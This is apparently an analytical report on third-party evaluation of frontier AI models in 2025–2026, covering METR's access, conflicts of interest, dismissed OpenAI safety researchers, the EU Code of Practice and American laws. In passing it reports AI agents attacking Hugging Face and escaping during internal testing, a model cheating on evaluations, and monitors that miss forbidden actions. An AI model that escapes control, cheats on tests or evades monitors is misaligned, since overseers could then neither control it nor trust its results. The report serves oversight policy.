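The deeper inquiries also take a lot of staff time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took up about a tenth of its technical staff, judging by Bot Mutiny's figure, and METR's donors pay for that work. Barnes says METR has to compete with AI companies on pay because it needs people who might otherwise work there. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so money was not its most pressing problem by late 2026. But an experienced researcher who spends weeks at Anthropic can't spend that time building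 the harder tests that METR needs.

These burdens come with having access, and evaluators would bear most of them even if they never complained. They affect how freely evaluators speak because an evaluator that has invested so much in a relationship has more to lose if it ends. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

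Adan and colleagues offer a more exact way to judge this dependence. They ask whether evaluators can do four things:

- choose what to test without the provider's approval;
- publish findings without restriction;
- continue testing from one model release to the next;
- run hostile tests without risking their access.

METR's pre-release work fails on the first two. It has managed the third with OpenAI, but only because OpenAI kept agreeing. The fourth looks better than one might expect, since both OpenAI and Anthropic let METR staff attack their monitoring systems and publish that they had found weaknesses. But an evaluator who tried the same thing without the company's agreement might get a very different response.

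Adan and colleagues applied these questions mainly to twelve African evaluation projects, not to METR. They found that groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding, data or models they needed had at most partial independence. METR is much richer than most of those groups and has its own funding, but it also lacks control over unreleased models.

### Gyges's case against METR

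Gyges called METR understaffed, said its authority could be revoked, and argued on 16 September 2026 that it was not independent of Anthropic. The last claim rests partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

Gyges compares this with accounting, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic by that standard, but still praises METR's professionalism and candour.

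METR says it tries to reduce such conflicts where possible and will disclose in its reports on companies any that remain. It turns down funding from AI companies and donations that their employees make or direct. The rule on donations matters because many of these employees are now rich enough to fund a nonprofit by themselves.

Anthropic hired Apollo to test Claude Opus 4, and Apollo later described its conflict-of-interest policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Kalkar and colleagues point out that a company that pays its evaluator can create a conflict of interest, but one that volunteers for a test without paying can still restrict what the evaluator reports.

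METR's financial rules don't address Gyges's point about friendships. An evaluator may hesitate, perhaps without noticing, to call a friend's work careless. But strict separation would be hard in a field this small, because the people best able to judge a training run have often worked at an AI company or shared an office with people who do. METR could reduce the problem by keeping staff with close ties off the relevant assessment, or by asking someone without such ties to review the draft.

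METR admitted that its need for good relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report. That admission supports Gyges's argument better than the shared office does. A reader drew the obvious conclusion in a comment below METR's post: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

The best reply to Gyges came seven weeks after the essay, when METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold. An evaluator that simply protected its friends would have had little reason to publish it. METR had also criticised Anthropic's evidence in May. Gyges went further and wrote that embedding METR looked like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic giving METR the evidence behind its published disagreement.

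The argument about authority remains strong because METR can refuse money and disclose its friendships but can't give itself a right to stay at Anthropic. Even a fixed contract may not be enough, since Apollo had an agreement for four months when it complained that OpenAI was narrowing its work.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the end of September 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its inquiry. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI said then that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

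On 8 October, the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR, and denied leaking the concerns The Information had reported on 1 September about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest Astra model. They wrote that abrupt dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak.

The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI had dismissed them:

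| Researcher | Role | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it |
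| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable | He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |

OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

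Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements. A company must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and even an employee whose job is to talk to METR can share something without permission. But Korbak's account is specific, and OpenAI has not said publicly what he did wrong. Wang's case doesn't appear to involve an outside evaluator, so one explanation may not fit all three cases.

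METR kept its access even though it spoke publicly about OpenAI's problems. On 30 September, its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack. METR published the results of its three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and its new agreement with OpenAI followed on 16 November. If Korbak's account is right, an employee lost his job over his dealings with METR while OpenAI kept working with it.

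The risk might plausibly fall on employees who help METR rather than on METR itself. Excluding METR after its inquiry would have drawn attention and deprived OpenAI of a credible tester, while dismissing an employee over confidential information is an ordinary personnel decision that the company can decline to explain. OpenAI may not have reasoned this way, but METR's good treatment doesn't guarantee the same for people who help it.

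The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right to make them. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records exist and which official answers are incomplete. Employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably say less, and evaluators may never learn what they missed. Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would reduce that risk and make real breaches easier to prove.

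The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI did not end its work with METR. Apollo's complaint two months later resembles the second fear, but no public evidence connects it to the dismissals.

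## What the statements changed

By late 2026, evaluators had much deeper access than in 2024, they disclosed more in their reports about the terms they worked under, and the EU had set a figure for adequate testing time. These changes followed the evaluators' public statements, but there is little sign that companies or lawmakers acted because of them. Evaluators were also making requests in private, and the incidents of 2026 gave companies other reasons to grant outsiders access.

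### Testing windows

Routine testing windows did not grow in any lasting way. METR had ten working days to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, and ten for each of the two Anthropic models it reported on in September 2026. In between, its testing time ranged from seven days for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5. Other evaluators often had less. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators still got days rather than weeks.

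The statements might still have kept testing times from shrinking. Companies were under pressure to release models quickly, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now improve its models more often. If a company would otherwise have cut METR's testing time from ten days to five, keeping it at ten was an achievement. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the statements prevented such a cut.

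Evaluators did get deeper access, and some of the improvements match specific complaints. In December 2024, METR said it didn't know how OpenAI had trained o1 to call tools. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving outside testers a guide to setting up its own scaffold. METR and Apollo both indicated in April 2025 that they could learn more from o3's internal reasoning, and that summer OpenAI let METR read some of GPT-5's reasoning traces. OpenAI did not say that the public remarks had prompted either change, and METR could have made the same requests privately.

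Companies may have offered deeper access but not more days because longer testing burdens them more. A company can share reasoning traces without moving its launch date, but a longer testing window means either delaying the release or handing over an earlier, less finished model. Longer testing also takes more staff time, because employees have to oversee the work, as Charnock and colleagues point out. An evaluator with deeper access might leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but companies can limit that risk with secure systems and confidentiality agreements.

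### Disclosure of days, checkpoints and review rights

OpenAI was already publishing METR's testing dates in September 2024, in the same system card as METR's first public reservation, so that reservation can't have prompted the practice. OpenAI later gave the length of METR's tests of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave UK AISI's testing time as three working days. Stating the testing time had become common by June 2026 but not universal, as METR gave no number of days for Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that month.

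Information about checkpoints was less dependable. OpenAI's o1 system card mentioned the earlier checkpoint, but a careful reader missed it. The public knows about the possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only because METR published its own timeline.

Disclosure of review rights changed the most. In 2025, METR began to explain in detail who had to approve its reports and what they could remove. OpenAI published excerpts from its testing contracts that November, and Transluce set out its terms with OpenAI at length a year later. This change is easier to credit to evaluators because they wrote most of the disclosures themselves, with OpenAI's permission.

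Evaluators have since tried to make openness a condition of their work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, calls for transparency about methods, findings, access and the broader terms of an evaluation. It also calls on companies to actively support this transparency, to let evaluators report disagreements with each other or with company staff, and to give evaluators full editorial control. OpenAI's agreements two months later met some of these conditions. For example, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about OpenAI's internal models.

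Outsiders can use such disclosures to compare companies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the external testing of eight companies' models with the standards in the EU's code of practice. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers. A company that discloses nothing about outside testing can look bad in such a comparison, so it has a reason to disclose even if no evaluator complains.

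### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed official standard for external evaluation. Independent experts wrote the Code as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and it came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume they comply with the Act if they follow the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI committed to signing that July, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

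The Code's safety chapter requires companies to test their most capable models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too, with two exceptions. One is for a model as safe as an older one that has already been through the process. This exception is narrow, because the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The other is for a company that searches early for a qualified evaluator, such as through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint one. It may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable.

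An appendix lists what evaluators should get:

- **Time** to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Access to the model**, including, where appropriate, its reasoning traces, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information** such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.
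- **Computing power and engineering help**, partly so that evaluators can fix bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is.

Companies also must not store or analyse an evaluator's inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This rule addresses a problem METR may have had in November 2025, when OpenAI supplied reasoning traces without "zero data retention".

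The 20 days are an example rather than a fixed minimum, so a company could argue that a narrow test needs less. The Code is also vague about how deep access should go. It calls for "appropriate" measures, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as matching their three access levels.

#### How the drafts changed

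The experts published drafts of the code on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Decoder reported that the first draft already called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The third made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed that change but complained that other safeguards had become much weaker since the first draft.

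The requirement for outside testing existed before the Financial Times story and METR's remark about o3 in April 2025. METR's statement about o1-preview came two months before the first draft, so it could have influenced the requirement somewhat, but governments and researchers were already discussing external testing.

The experts may have added the 20 days between March and July, after the third draft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies based mainly on that draft, commits companies to giving outside assessors "adequate time and resources" but doesn't specify how much time. In a separate passage on outside review of a company's safety case, METR left the number of days blank. This suggests that the third draft had no figure, although METR may simply have left it out.

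The timing may fit the theory that the complaints of April 2025 influenced the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The experts drafting the Code were finishing it around then and taking feedback on the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Some lobbyists wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment without requiring it, or objected that the time and access it demanded went far beyond normal practice. News of rushed testing at OpenAI might have helped the experts resist this pressure.

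The appendix gives no source for the 20-day figure, and evaluators could have suggested it in their feedback. The instruction to fix bugs and refusals shows that the experts understood the problems evaluators face, but they could have learned about these from METR's reports or from any competent tester. The statements plausibly contributed to the figure, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

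#### Practice under the Code

The AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 a month after enforcement began, and METR had half of the Code's 20 days, so the written figure had not yet changed how much time METR usually got. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because METR ran only a few tests of its own and another evaluator may have had longer.

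The Code is weaker on public disclosure than on testing time. Companies have to send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but that doesn't necessarily inform the public. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on what evaluators should disclose, pointed out two gaps in the Code's third draft. Companies apparently had to check outside auditors for conflicts of interest but did not have to describe those checks in the report. The draft also didn't explain how experts outside the AI Office could review the work.

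### Illinois and other American laws

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as Charnock and colleagues quote the law in their paper on embedded assessments. The audits start in 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues, who also describe the other American measures:

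| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Lets the state approve independent verification organisations, but doesn't require companies to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
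| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Starts a pilot in which the state can select up to five such organisations |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Lets a state commission study whether they would be feasible and useful |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Would require an assessment of large developers every six months |

An auditor under SB 315 checks whether a company obeys the law, which need not involve testing a new model before its release. If the company's framework promises external evaluators 20 business days for testing, an auditor could find from the records that they got only 10. But if the framework promises no particular number, the auditor may have nothing to compare the 10 days with.

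The Illinois law could still make it safer for an evaluator to complain. A company can currently decline every outside test without giving a reason, but from 2028 it will have to hire an auditor every year. If the auditor says it lacked the time to finish, the company may have trouble showing that it has met its duty. But the company chooses the auditor, so it could pick one that asks for less.

SB 315 is the only measure in the table that will require a company to bring in an outsider, and that requirement had not yet taken effect by December 2026. The measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, mostly concern who may evaluate and how often, not how many days the work should take.

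Kalkar and colleagues link the legislation to growing public demand. In a 2026 poll they cite, 86% of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that slowed AI development. Few of the people polled are likely to have read METR's methods notes. The evaluators' statements may have helped the specialists who draft such bills, but the laws don't closely follow what the evaluators asked for.

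### Release dates

No company is known to have delayed a release because an evaluator said it had too little time. OpenAI released o1-preview three days after METR's testing ended, although METR could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a verdict from Apollo. The closest case was in 2025, when Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of the model's behaviour, not the length of the test. Anthropic released a later version, and there is no public sign that the advice changed the release date.

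Most of the statements became public after the company had decided to release the model, so they could not have delayed it. METR's reservations about o1-preview appeared in the system card that OpenAI published with the model, and its remark about o3 also came out when the model did. To affect the decision, an evaluator would have had to object in private. A company that then delayed an unannounced launch by a week would have no need to tell anyone, so such delays may have happened without leaving public evidence.

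Companies seldom report acting even on evaluators' findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Casper and his colleagues identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

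These figures probably understate what companies do. A company might strengthen a safeguard because of an outside report and never say so, and the study would count that as no response. But a company that doesn't publicly respond to a dangerous ability is unlikely to announce that it is postponing a launch because the tester needs two more weeks. A complaint about testing time doesn't give the company something specific to fix, as a finding about the model would, because it only means there may be a problem nobody has found.

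### The 2026 incidents and the debate on slowing down

The biggest change in access came in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and politicians and company leaders were debating whether to slow AI development. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the pledges to "mounting public and political pressure". Dario Amodei presented Anthropic's pledge as part of his plan to slow the industry, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in that plan. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI linked its four agreements to the White House Accord when it announced them in November. Neither company is known to have cited evaluators' complaints about short tests as its reason.

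The pledges also fit the incidents better than they fit the complaints about short testing time. The companies promised access to their internal systems and staff, which would help an outsider find out why agents had escaped during internal testing. If the complaints had been the main cause, the companies would probably have promised more testing days before each release. Charnock and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as their most notable example of what testing before release leaves out.

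The incidents can't fully explain evaluators' deeper access, because it began before them. OpenAI let METR read reasoning traces in 2025. In March 2026, a METR employee worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, and four companies shared information about their internal agents for METR's Frontier Risk Report. The attack in July probably turned occasional experiments into a public commitment and made it harder for other companies to object. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues.

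Evaluators influenced the form of the response because they had already identified the problems with late testing. When Apollo Research called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, it cited METR's January 2025 argument about harm inside companies. In their earlier paper, Charnock and colleagues cited METR and the British institute to argue that short windows lead to shallow tests. These citations are the best direct evidence that the statements had an effect, but they come from other evaluators and researchers, not from the companies.

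Without the statements, OpenAI would still have needed someone credible to investigate the attack, but it might have had fewer good candidates. METR had shown in 2025 that it would publish awkward details such as the late bug warning, so its account of the attack was more believable than one from a tester that had never complained.

By early 2025, METR was raising concerns about both testing time and internal risk, and the companies took up the concern about internal risk only after an incident had proved it. This weakens a possible criticism that complaints about time distracted from the larger problem, since another ten days with the final version of a model would not have prevented the attack.

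### Access and usable evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), the title of an article from the American think tank Brookings, sums up an objection to treating the September pledges as a success in themselves. The article discusses how to ensure that evaluators' results are useful now that important AI companies have promised them access.

Several of METR's evaluations show the difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had good access but no sound way to score a model that cheated so much. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators had more records than they could read in the time they had. In its autumn 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, METR could use evidence that its readers could not, because the company removed much of it from the public report.

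Access gives an evaluator evidence about a claim only if the evaluator would have seen something different had the claim been false. If nobody has decided what a failure would look like, an evaluator could spend months reading a company's records and learn little about whether its monitoring works. It would be better to have an agent attempt a forbidden action 100 times and count how often the monitor notices. If the monitor misses 30 attempts, readers can understand that result without seeing the company's code.

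Apollo's proposal for embedded evaluations is roughly that the developer would make specific safety claims, and the evaluator would try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to what the evaluator examined. The record would state the system's version, its permitted uses and anything left out of the review. A new version would need a new assessment. This would have helped readers of the o1 results, who were unsure which ones applied to the model on sale. It would also add work for evaluators, who already struggle to keep up with new releases.

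To make companies respond, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, including any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company would make a senior employee formally accountable for the response and publish a plan listing the recommendations it intends to adopt. Serious disputes would go to its board or another oversight body. The company could remove sensitive information from the evaluator's report, but could not remove a finding just because it disliked it.

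METR's 2025 review of gpt-oss-120b came close to this, because METR published its judgement of whether OpenAI had carried out METR's most urgent recommendations. An evaluator could treat a request for more time the same way, stating how many extra days it needs and for which experiments. The company would then have to agree or explain why it refused, and readers could check whether the next test was longer.
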